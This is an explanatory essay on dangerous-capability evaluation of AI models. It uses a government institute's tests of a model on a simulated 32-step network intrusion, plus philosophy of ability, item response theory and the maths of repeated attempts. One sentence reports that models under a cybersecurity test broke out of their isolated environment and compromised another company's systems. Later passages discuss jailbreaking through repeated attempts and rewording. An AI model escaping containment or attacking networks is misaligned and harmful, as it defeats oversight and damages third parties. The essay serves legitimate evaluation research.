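# Dangerous AI capability: a yes-or-no property or a success rate that depends on attempts and effort

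## What is being asked when people ask whether a model is dangerous?

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is an AI model's ability to do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Companies and governments test for these abilities, usually to inform decisions about a model's release or safeguards. The result is often a fraction, though people had hoped for a yes or a no. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company's network, and the model completed the attack three times.

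The simulation, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from reconnaissance (finding out what is on the network) to takeover of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Most earlier hacking tests set isolated puzzles, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text. The simulation instead imitates a real intrusion, which involves dozens of linked actions across many machines. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model had completed it before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

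By AISI's figures, Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. It seems reasonable to say that the model can carry out the attack, since it is very unlikely to have completed all 32 steps three times by accident. It seems just as reasonable to say that it can't do so reliably, since most of its attempts failed. The seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, more than half the attack. A model can succeed at almost every step it tries and still have a modest success rate on the whole attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, which they surely are not, a model would need to pass each one about 96% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts.

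Even a settled "yes" would apply only to the simulation. The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Whether any of this makes the model dangerous also depends on who uses it and what they could already do. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm. According to Musheno, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had broken out of their isolated environment and compromised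 the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, so the step from simulation to real networks is not purely hypothetical.

### What goes into one attempt

The ten attempts started from the same place and ended differently because language models produce text partly at random. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The model then computes the next set of probabilities from the text so far, including the new token, so an early difference affects everything after it. One attempt might begin by scanning a server and another by reading a configuration file, and after a few hundred actions the two have little in common.

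Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between identical runs on a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They ran three models in various set-ups, ten times each, for 60,000 runs in total. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, and runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

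They also tried to remove the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to zero. At that setting the model should always take the likeliest token, but the results still varied because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers process requests together. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and only 20.4% at zero. The score at zero is therefore the success rate of a different set-up, not a truer measure of the same one.

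Each attempt also has a token budget, the most text a model may read and write before the attempt ends. AISI set it at 100 million tokens for The Last Ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that such limits keep tests affordable and comparable, but they also make failures hard to interpret, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a larger budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares a tight budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. On The Last Ones, for example, no model that AISI tested finished on a budget below 30 million tokens.

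A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software, tools and instructions that turn this text into action by passing the model's commands to a computer, returning the output and keeping a record of what has happened so far. Small choices in the scaffold's design matter. In the main experiments of McFadyen and colleagues, whenever the record grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary so that a model could keep working past the limit on how much text it can take in at once. In their hacking tests, the set-up also showed the model whether it had completed the task, help that a real intruder may not have. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its scaffold together.

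Evaluators can put more or less work into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance through better prompts, better scaffolds, more computation, or fine-tuning (further training on the kind of task in question). The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test obtained and the best that anyone could obtain from the same model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes one developer as saying that the resources spent on elicitation should reflect those available to the people the developer worries about. That is sensible, though the review notes that the developer gives little detail on what those resources are.

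A capability evaluation is a test that fixes all these choices in a protocol and reports what the model did under it. Many AI companies then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the wording that several companies use. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk is to remove bottlenecks by automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". This wording doesn't specify a success rate, number of attempts or token budget, so someone has to judge whether a model that completes an attack on an undefended network in three of ten attempts has reached the level.

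### A coin and a sealed box

The question is difficult partly because "30%" can describe two different kinds of uncertainty. One is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation. If a bent coin is known to land heads 30% of the time, nobody can say how the next toss will fall, and studying the coin for longer will not help. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) defines aleatory uncertainty as covering fluctuations that occur "even under fully known conditions".

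If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a sealed box contains something, the 30% reflects their ignorance of a fixed fact rather than a chance process, because the box is already either empty or not. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and opening the box ends it.

When an attacker's model fails at a harmful task, the danger depends heavily on whether trying again would help. If the model can't do the task at all, more attempts gain the attacker nothing, just as an empty box stays empty however often it is opened. If the model succeeds some of the time, the attacker can keep trying and will probably succeed eventually, just as someone who keeps tossing a coin will soon get heads.

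The model finished three of AISI's ten attempts, so chance seems to affect the outcome. If the model simply could or could not finish under this protocol, all ten attempts would have ended the same way. Its true success rate is unknown. A model with a true rate of 30% would finish exactly three of ten attempts about 27% of the time, one with a rate of 15% would do so about 13% of the time, and one with a rate of 50% about 12% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten extends from roughly 7% to 65%. More attempts would narrow that range but would not make the result of any one attempt more predictable. AISI has said much the same about its other hacking tests, where its samples were large enough to show a trend but too small to pin down true success rates.

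People also want to know whether a better scaffold would have raised Mythos Preview's success rate to 90%, and whether the model could finish at all if a security team were watching the network. Both questions have answers, but the ten attempts were not a test of either one.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is not entirely firm. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a person who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the toss better than chance, so what counts as chance depends on the analysis one has chosen. Similarly, a language model's random draws come from a computer that could in principle replay them. Calling the variation chance is still reasonable, because neither testers nor attackers ordinarily control those details. *The use of multiple models within an organisation*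 (2020) observes that the two uncertainties merge into a single probability for a person who cares about only one toss. The distinction would hardly matter if an attacker had one attempt under the exact conditions of the test, but attackers can usually try again and try differently.

### Two short answers

People who discuss these results tend to take one of two simple positions. The yes-or-no position treats a capability as something a model either has or lacks. A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, and nothing in it changed between the seven attempts that failed and the three that worked. On this view, the three successes settle the matter, and the seven failures show only that something got in the way, such as an unlucky early choice or a budget that ran out. The position is practical because companies word their thresholds this way, a developer must eventually release a model or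 hold it back, and an intruder needs to get in only once. Its weakness is that a "yes" requires very little. A model that succeeded once in a million attempts would also have the capability and, strictly speaking, so might a program that typed random commands for long enough.

On the protocol answer, a model has no yes-or-no property of being dangerous, only a success rate under particular conditions. Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts with this scaffold, on this undefended network, with 100 million tokens, and changing any of those conditions changes the rate. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, come close to this view when they write that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". They audited thousands of academic papers that test language models and found that, among papers on reasoning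 models (models that can work through a problem at length before answering), only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether that ability was switched on. AISI's *More compute, more capability* goes further and describes capability as a curve, with performance rising as the budget grows.

The protocol answer cannot easily explain why anyone runs the test. No criminal will use AISI's set-up, and a company could learn nothing about what criminals could do from a result that held only inside AISI's laboratory. In practice, people who insist on protocols also make claims about what models could do outside them. McFadyen and colleagues warn that fixed budgets can "understate" what models can do, and AISI expects that Mythos Preview would have done better with more than 100 million tokens. A score can understate what a model can do only if that ability is something other than the score.

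The choice between these answers affects what companies do. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. No threshold required this, because Anthropic's policy had by then dropped its category for cyber risk, as Anterola and colleagues note. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks.

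On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview finished six. If dangerous capability is a yes-or-no property, both models have it and should face the same safeguards. If it is a success rate under a particular test protocol, a company or regulator must first decide what rate, at what budget, is too high. They must then account for the small sample, since two successes in ten attempts are barely distinguishable from three. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, which could fall on either side of a threshold depending on the budget used in the test.

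Treating a capability as a yes-or-no property also changes estimates of risk. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attacks in a year, the probability that each succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year and each success does $1 million of damage. A success rate of 0.3 gives an expected loss of $300 million, while entering "yes" as 1 gives $1 billion and entering "no" as 0 gives zero. The 0.3 is itself an imperfect estimate because it comes from a simulated network that nobody was defending. Anterola and colleagues caution that results from such simulations do not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed, but they use them because they know of no better public evidence.

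## Is a capability something a model either has or lacks?

Philosophers have argued for centuries, mostly with people in mind, about what, if anything, an ability is beyond a record of performance. The classic proposal, which David Hume suggested in 1748, is called the conditional analysis. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025), a person has the ability to perform an action if and only if she would perform it if she tried.

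Two of the encyclopedia's counterexamples have close parallels in AI testing. In the first, a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. It is therefore false that she would have made it if she had tried, yet she is surely still able to sink easy putts. A failed attempt at a simulated attack resembles this missed putt. In the second, from Keith Lehrer, a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets would take one if she chose to, but she can't bring herself to choose to. A model whose training makes it refuse harmful requests resembles this person.

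Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to machines. On their account, a model has a capability if there is some set of conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By "the model" they mean only the mathematical function that takes in text and scores every possible next token, so prompts, sampling settings and scaffolds all count as conditions. A poor result with one scaffold therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability, because it might reliably succeed under other conditions. This makes sense of AISI's expectation that Mythos Preview would have done better with more tokens, since the capability belongs to the model itself and a score reflects how the model did under only one set of conditions.

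### What "trying" means for a language model

Harding and Sharadin count a language model as trying to do a task when that is the best explanation of its output, without assuming that the model wants anything. They propose to check this by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, the answer should change when the 23 becomes a 24, and should stay the same when the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt had included an instruction to answer 57 to everything, the answer would still be correct, but it would not change with the numbers, so the model would not be adding.

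This happens in real tests too. Harding and Sharadin describe how BERT, an early language model, scored well on a test of whether one statement follows from others. It relied largely on rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer.

The check also separates failed attempts from outputs that were not attempts at the task. Harding and Sharadin would have an evaluator run many versions of a task under several sets of conditions, discard the non-attempts, including refusals, and measure how often the rest succeed. They think the usual training against harmful requests mostly changes how often a model tries, with little effect on its success rate when it does try. The seven unfinished attacks on The Last Ones would stay in the count, since the model completed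 about 18 steps on average and was almost certainly attempting the task.

An evaluator who is free to discard failures could find capabilities everywhere, so Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to fix the check in advance. They also distrust conclusions that rest on the few outputs left after discarding. But their check works better for arithmetic than for long tasks, because it requires the same output after an irrelevant change, and two runs of an agent soon diverge even when nothing changes. For a simulated attack, an evaluator would have to compare what the attempts targeted, such as particular machines and passwords, and ignore differences in wording. Harding and Sharadin accept that the check won't suit every capability.

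Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin concede that most people would then say the model had lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. This is a problem for their account, so they suggest also requiring that the model have some real probability of doing whatever would lead to the result. They note that the case is hypothetical, because clever prompts and light fine-tuning can undo this kind of training.

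They give no figure for how reliably a model must do something to count as having the capability. They say the threshold depends on the capability, and that for a harmful one such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern. So on this account a model either has a capability or lacks it, but the cut-off depends on what people care about rather than on the model.

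### Ability as a proportion

Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020) makes the sliding scale part of the definition of ability. On her "success view", a person has the ability to do something if she succeeds in a "sufficiently high" proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. A darts player can hit the bull's-eye, for example, if she hits it in enough of the situations in which she intends to. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate. She distinguishes it from the track record, the proportion of actual attempts that succeeded, which is evidence about the modal success rate. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten are a track record, and its true success rate under AISI's protocol is a modal success rate for one narrow set of situations.

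Ability then comes in degrees, and for Jaster the degree depends on quality as well as reliability. If two pianists always get to the end of a piece but only one plays it well, that one has more of the ability. AISI's figure of three in ten measures only reliability, because a stealthy attack counts the same as one that would have set off every alarm.

Jaster lets the context determine what success rate counts as "sufficiently high". We would not say that a surgeon can perform an operation if she completes it only three times in ten. But a burglar who can open three front doors in ten is able to burgle, because he loses little when he fails and can try the next door.

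Jaster's view also explains a distinction that causes confusion in many arguments about AI. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court still has the general ability to serve. When she stands at the service line with a ball and racket, she also has what philosophers call the specific ability, meaning she can serve there and then. For Jaster, both abilities are success rates, and they differ in which facts we hold fixed. To judge whether Fred can do a handstand in general, we hold his strength and balance fixed and ignore his broken arm, but we take the arm into account when judging whether he can do one now.

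If we hold every fact fixed, including the random draws that select a language model's tokens, an attempt will always end the same way, so the success rate must be 0% or 100%. The yes-or-no position is correct in this extreme case, but it doesn't help anyone plan ahead, because nobody knows the draws beforehand.

Many safeguards remove only specific abilities. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model and filter together can't do the harmful task, but the model itself keeps its general ability, and anyone who obtained the model without the filter could use that ability.

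Jaster writes mainly about agents with intentions, and a language model may not have intentions. Harding and Sharadin's check for whether a model is trying could replace intention. Jaster also extends her view to abilities that involve no intention, such as digestion, by using a trigger instead. For a language model, the trigger could be a user's request.

### Lucky hits and brute force

The philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime and can't do it again. He concluded that doing something once does not prove an ability to do it. Jaster's view leads to the same conclusion about general ability, because one hit is far too small a proportion of successes.

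Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, disagrees in part. He imagines a five-year-old, Susie, who throws wildly and hits the bull's-eye about once in 1,000 throws. Asked for the chance that Susie will be able to hit it at 3 pm, people naturally answer 0.1%. If ability required control over the result, the answer would be zero, because she certainly lacks that control. Mandelkern concludes that anyone who tries and succeeds was able to do it on that occasion, though he accepts that one lucky hit doesn't prove a general ability. A network's owner has reason to agree with him about single occasions, since an intrusion counts even if it succeeded by luck. But to forecast the number of intrusions, the owner needs to know the success rate.

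Repeated attempts can show whether successes could plausibly be luck like Susie's. At her rate, the chance of hitting the bull's-eye exactly three times in ten throws is about one in 8 million, so Mythos Preview's three completed attacks were not flukes of that kind. One success in 1,000 attempts, however, would match Susie's rate.

Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate, but not for an extremely low one. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. It has some chance of producing any text, including a working attack, yet they hold that very few claims about its abilities are true. To see why, suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and one particular command of 20 tokens would open a network. UNIFORM's chance of writing that command on each try is one in 10^100. A computer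 that had made a billion tries a second since the beginning of the universe would have made about 4 × 10^26. UNIFORM would eventually succeed with unlimited tries, but it would have almost no chance of succeeding in that time, even if trillions of other commands worked equally well.

Harder cases lie between UNIFORM and a competent attacker. Suppose a model, like Susie, succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and software runs it up to 5,000 times, stopping at the first success. If the attempts are independent, the combination succeeds more than 99% of the time. Harding and Sharadin let the conditions around a model vary freely, so their definition seems to allow this software, and the model would then have the capability. That matters only if someone could make 5,000 attempts and survive the failed ones. A claim about ability therefore has to specify an amount of effort that some real user could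 make.

To demonstrate a capability, a model also has to do better than chance would with the same effort. A program can open any four-digit lock by trying all 10,000 codes, so a model that needs thousands of tries has shown no skill at lock-picking. Likewise, a score of 30% is weak evidence of skill on an exam with four options per question, where guessing averages 25%, but strong evidence on a 32-step attack, which random commands would almost never complete.

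### A fixed property that sets a rate

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, have long had a formula that combines a fixed property with an uncertain result. They developed it for school and aptitude tests, in which a pupil's ability stays put during the exam but any one answer may go wrong. The approach is item response theory, and its common two-parameter version is:

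P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a test-taker succeeds at a task, and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. *BRIDGE* (2026), which applies the formula to AI models, notes that the chance is exactly 50% when ability equals difficulty.

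Suppose a model has ability 1 and a task has difficulty 1.5 and discrimination 1.7. Then a(θ − b) is 1.7 × (−0.5), or −0.85, and the formula gives a 30% chance of success. If the task's difficulty were 0, the same model would succeed 85% of the time, and if it were 3, only 3% of the time. A model with ability 2 would succeed at the original task 70% of the time. Each model's ability stays the same from one attempt to the next, and it determines how often the model succeeds at a given task, just as the shape of a bent coin determines how often it lands heads.

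Under the same formula, the yes-or-no position is nearly right when a task's discrimination is high. If the original task had a discrimination of 10 instead of 1.7, the weaker model would succeed less than 1% of the time and the stronger one more than 99%. As discrimination rises further, the curve approaches a step, with certain failure below the task's difficulty and certain success above it. Evaluators can measure how close a task comes to a step, and Mythos Preview's 30% success rate on The Last Ones suggests that the task is not a clean step for that model.

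A third parameter accounts for guessing. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits a version with a floor, c, the success rate of a minimally capable model. The probability of success becomes c plus (1 − c) times the earlier formula. On a question with four options, c would be about 0.25, so a model with a 30% chance from skill alone would have a 47.5% chance of answering correctly.

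The formula doesn't specify what the 30% is a percentage of, which matters a great deal to an attacker. The model might succeed in 30% of repeated attempts at one task, like tosses of the bent coin. Or it might always solve three in ten tasks of that difficulty and never solve the other seven. Tests that give each model a single try at each task can't distinguish these possibilities. Repeated attempts at the same task can, and AISI's repeated attempts at one simulation show at least some variation between attempts, as with the coin.

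### How well the formula predicts what AI systems do

To use the formula, a researcher has to estimate ability and difficulty together from a table of successes and failures. Once the tasks' parameters are known, a new model is simpler to place. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) keeps them fixed and finds the ability that makes the new model's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. A model that fails every task is hard to place, because any sufficiently low ability would fit its results. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), which tests predictions on 100 questions from school mathematics contests, leaves out every model that solved none of them.

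*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula of the same shape to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, giving each model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty. The fit explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Because the formula was fitted to these same scores, the figures don't show how well it predicts new tasks. A firmer test used each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a set success rate. The paper related capability to time horizon using about 60% of the models, and in the remaining models capability accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizon.

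Ho and colleagues' single number misses differences between kinds of task. Anthropic's Claude models did better than it predicted on a software repair test, and several did worse on a test that used images. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't capture a model's capabilities and that they chose it for simplicity. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence for two planning abilities, whereas the simplest formula assumes one. If even planning involves two abilities, a single figure for "cyber capability" probably hides many differences.

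That planning study also treats each combination of a model and its test conditions as a separate test-taker, so the ability it estimates belongs to the combination, much like the protocol answer. Harding and Sharadin would instead credit the model with whatever it could do under the best conditions. The formula can be used to estimate either ability, so an evaluator has to decide which one to measure.

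Predicting success on a task that no model has tried is harder, because nobody knows the task's difficulty. *Beyond Scores* (2026) gives every unseen question the same neutral difficulty and relies on which finer-grained abilities the question needs. Across 41 models, its predictions of right and wrong answers beat the baselines in every comparison, including when the abilities came from one benchmark and the questions from another. The comparisons measured how well the predictions ranked questions a model got right above those it got wrong. A method can rank questions well and still get the success rates wrong, for example by predicting 30% where the true rate is 10%.

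In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object that item response parameters depend heavily on which models and benchmarks went into the estimate. They used a language model to rate the demands of 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge, following written guidelines. For each of 15 models, they then trained a simple predictor of whether the model would answer a question correctly, based on these ratings and a rating of how guessable the question was. These predictors did better on individual questions than methods that learned from the text alone, and their advantage was greatest on new tasks and new benchmarks. An average score is much worse for predicting individual results. Zhou and colleagues point out that a 79.8% average on a mathematics contest gives no informed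 estimate for any one problem, even one known to be easy.

One of their scales is volume, the amount of work packed into a task. Ten simple sums marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one sum, though they require no more mathematical skill. Zhou and colleagues warn that such bundles make a model look less capable than it is, because small errors add up. A 32-step attack is such a bundle. The warning is fair for an estimate of the model's skill at each step, but an estimate of harm should include these errors, because a real intruder also has to get through all the steps.

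These results support the idea that one or a few fairly stable properties underlie the scores and carry over to new questions. But the results come from benchmarks, mostly from questions with short, checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence that a model's results on one simulated network predict its results on another, let alone on a real one.

### What a complete claim contains

People can say that someone "can swim" without further detail because everyone has roughly the same idea of how far, in what water and how often. There are no such shared expectations for AI models, so a complete claim about capability has to specify the model, the class of tasks, the effort and a minimum probability of success.

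For Mythos Preview, the claim might be that the model has at least a 7% probability of completing The Last Ones with AISI's scaffold in one attempt of up to 100 million tokens. The 7% is the low end of the 95% confidence interval. This is a modest claim, but UNIFORM could not come close to meeting it with the same number of tokens. It becomes a claim about dangerous capability only when someone widens the class of tasks to real networks of a certain kind, and the ten attempts don't provide a probability for those. Estimating it would require evidence of how much harder those networks are than The Last Ones, which is the b in the formula.

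## How does the chance of success change when a model gets many attempts?

Someone whose model fails at a task can simply run it again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that each starts afresh and the result of one has no effect on the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, which gives:

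P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% single-attempt success rate has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and 95% within 300. For any small single-attempt success rate p, it takes about 1/p attempts to reach 63% and about 3/p to reach 95%.

If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones is 30%, it has a 66% chance of finishing within three attempts and 97% within ten. If the true rate is 7%, the low end of the confidence interval, its chance of finishing within ten is about 52%.

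### One average, many different tasks

The formula uses the success rate on a single task, but most test results are averages over many tasks. Suppose two models each try 1,000 tasks once. Model A has a 1% chance on every task, while model B always solves the same ten tasks and never solves the others. Both score about 1%. Given 300 attempts at each task, model A will solve about 950 of them, while model B will still solve ten. A second attempt at each task would be enough to tell them apart, because model B would repeat all its successes and model A would repeat hardly any.

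Real models fall somewhere between the two. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Putting 35% into the formula gives an 82% chance of success within four attempts. The correct answer is 69%, which comes from applying the formula to each kind of task separately and then averaging over all tasks.

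Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, the average success rate overstates what retrying will achieve, because many of the extra attempts go to tasks the model would have solved anyway.

Attempts at the same task are correlated for anyone who doesn't know how hard the task is. In the example, the first attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds 35% of the time. If it fails, the task is probably one of the hard ones, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds drops to about 25%. The attempts are still independent for a given p, so one failure doesn't cause the next, but each failure is evidence that p is low.

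Repeating a task also adds less information about a model's general success rate than trying a new one. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and estimated how far the average success rate might be from the average over all tasks of that kind. The standard error was 2.5 percentage points when they treated the results as 400 separate pieces of evidence, and 7.3 points when they accounted for there being only 20 tasks. More attempts would give more precise success rates on those 20 tasks but no information about tasks outside the set. The same limit applies to AISI's ten attempts at The Last Ones, which were all at a single task.

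### Where the power law comes from

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran language models up to 10,000 times on each problem in several mathematics and programming benchmarks, and counted the problems solved at least once. The models are long out of date, but the results show how far real tasks depart from the simple formula.

Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had the same 0.02% chance of being solved, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86%. A stronger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt and 56% within 250. If every fault had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. The 56% still beat the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. Five attempts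 by the DeepSeek model fixed slightly more faults than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about a fifth of the price.

On a single task, the formula makes the chance of failure fall exponentially, so each additional attempt multiplies it by the same factor. Across a set of problems, Brown and colleagues found that the share left unsolved fell more like a power law, so each further reduction by the same proportion required multiplying the number of attempts by a constant factor. This pattern held for most, but not all, combinations of model and task.

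Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They used Brown and colleagues' data for a family of small models on 128 mathematics problems, and another team's data on repeated jailbreaking attempts with 159 harmful prompts. Jailbreaking means getting a model to comply with a harmful request that its training makes it refuse. On each individual problem or prompt, failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, and the power law appeared only in the average across them.

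After k attempts, a model has probably solved the tasks on which its success rate is well above 1/k. The unsolved tasks are mostly those with rates around 1/k or lower, so the unsolved share depends on how many very hard tasks there are. If success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share is the average of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. On a single task with a 50% success rate, by contrast, the chance that every attempt fails is about 0.1% after 10 attempts and less than one in 10^30 after 100.

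Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a large number of attempts k, the share of tasks left unsolved falls in proportion to k^(−b) if, and under mild conditions only if, the number of tasks with success rates near zero follows a matching power law. The more of these tasks there are, the smaller b is. Cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts when b is 1 and 100 times as many when b is 0.5.

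An exception in the jailbreaking data fits the explanation. Attacks on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, succeeded faster than any power law would allow. All 159 prompts worked on that model within the permitted number of attempts, so no nearly impossible prompts slowed the average down.

Evaluators can better forecast the effect of retrying by estimating how success rates are spread across tasks and applying the formula for repeated attempts to the whole spread. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested this on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, using five attempts per task to predict results over 60. Treating each task's observed rate as its true rate gave average errors of 13 to 15 percentage points, partly because a task the model failed all five times then counts as impossible. Estimating the spread cut the errors to between 1 and 7 points.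 All of the benchmarks tested reasoning, and models succeeded on them fairly often. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) includes a theorem that a fixed number of attempts per task does not in general determine the success rate within many more attempts. Such forecasts therefore depend partly on the assumed shape of the spread, most of all when success rates are too small to observe.

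### Four attempts at 262 tasks

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) shows the spread for recent models on reverse engineering, a skill that matters to hackers. It means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. The researchers wrote 19 private programs and turned them into 262 tasks by compiling them in different ways and adding protections against analysis. Each task has six parts, and an attempt succeeds only if it gets all six right.

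In one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made four attempts at every task, with its safeguards against hacking requests switched off and no limit on its budget. It succeeded in 922 of the 1,048 attempts, or 88%. Its successes were spread like this:

| Successful attempts out of four | Tasks | Tasks expected if every task had an 88% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 191 | 157 |
| 3 | 33 | 86 |
| 2 | 23 | 18 |
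| 1 | 13 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | fewer than 1 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 260 of the 262 tasks (99%) at least once. If it had an 88% chance of solving every task on each attempt, it would be expected to solve 34 fewer tasks four times out of four, and far fewer only once. So the tasks differ in difficulty even for a model that can solve nearly all of them. It seems almost certain to solve most tasks on any given attempt, while its chance on a few dozen seems closer to 50%.

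The difference matters more for weaker models. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, succeeded in 55.8% of its attempts. With the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved 96% of the tasks within four attempts, but it solved only 68.7%. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 53.9% of its attempts and solved 61.8% of the tasks within four, compared with about 95% if its chance had been the same on every task.

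Mythos 5.1 resembles the imaginary model B. It succeeded in about 97% or more of its attempts to decode network protocols and file formats, whatever programming language the original was in, but in 16% or fewer of its attempts to find hidden behaviour in games or to clean up after synthetic malware. Its average of 54% poorly describes its chances on almost any of these tasks.

Retrying can still raise the success rate on some tasks to nearly 100%. On a game written in the programming language Rust, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 36% of its attempts but solved 15 of the 16 versions within four attempts. That is at least as good as the formula predicts if every version has a 36% chance of success per attempt. But these were 16 versions of a single game, so they give little reason to expect the same on other games, and the benchmark contains only 19 programs.

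The test also kept the conditions the same across attempts, but a real user can change them. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports results for reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The median model scored 71%. It answered 46% of the questions correctly under every wording, and 87% under at least one. Rewording a failed request may therefore work better than repeating it, even on a question where repetition would never work.

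### At least once or every time

The same arithmetic applies to reliability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts succeed with probability p^k. A model with a 99% success rate has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure. Its 63% chance of failing at least once is the same as the chance that a model with a 1% success rate will succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

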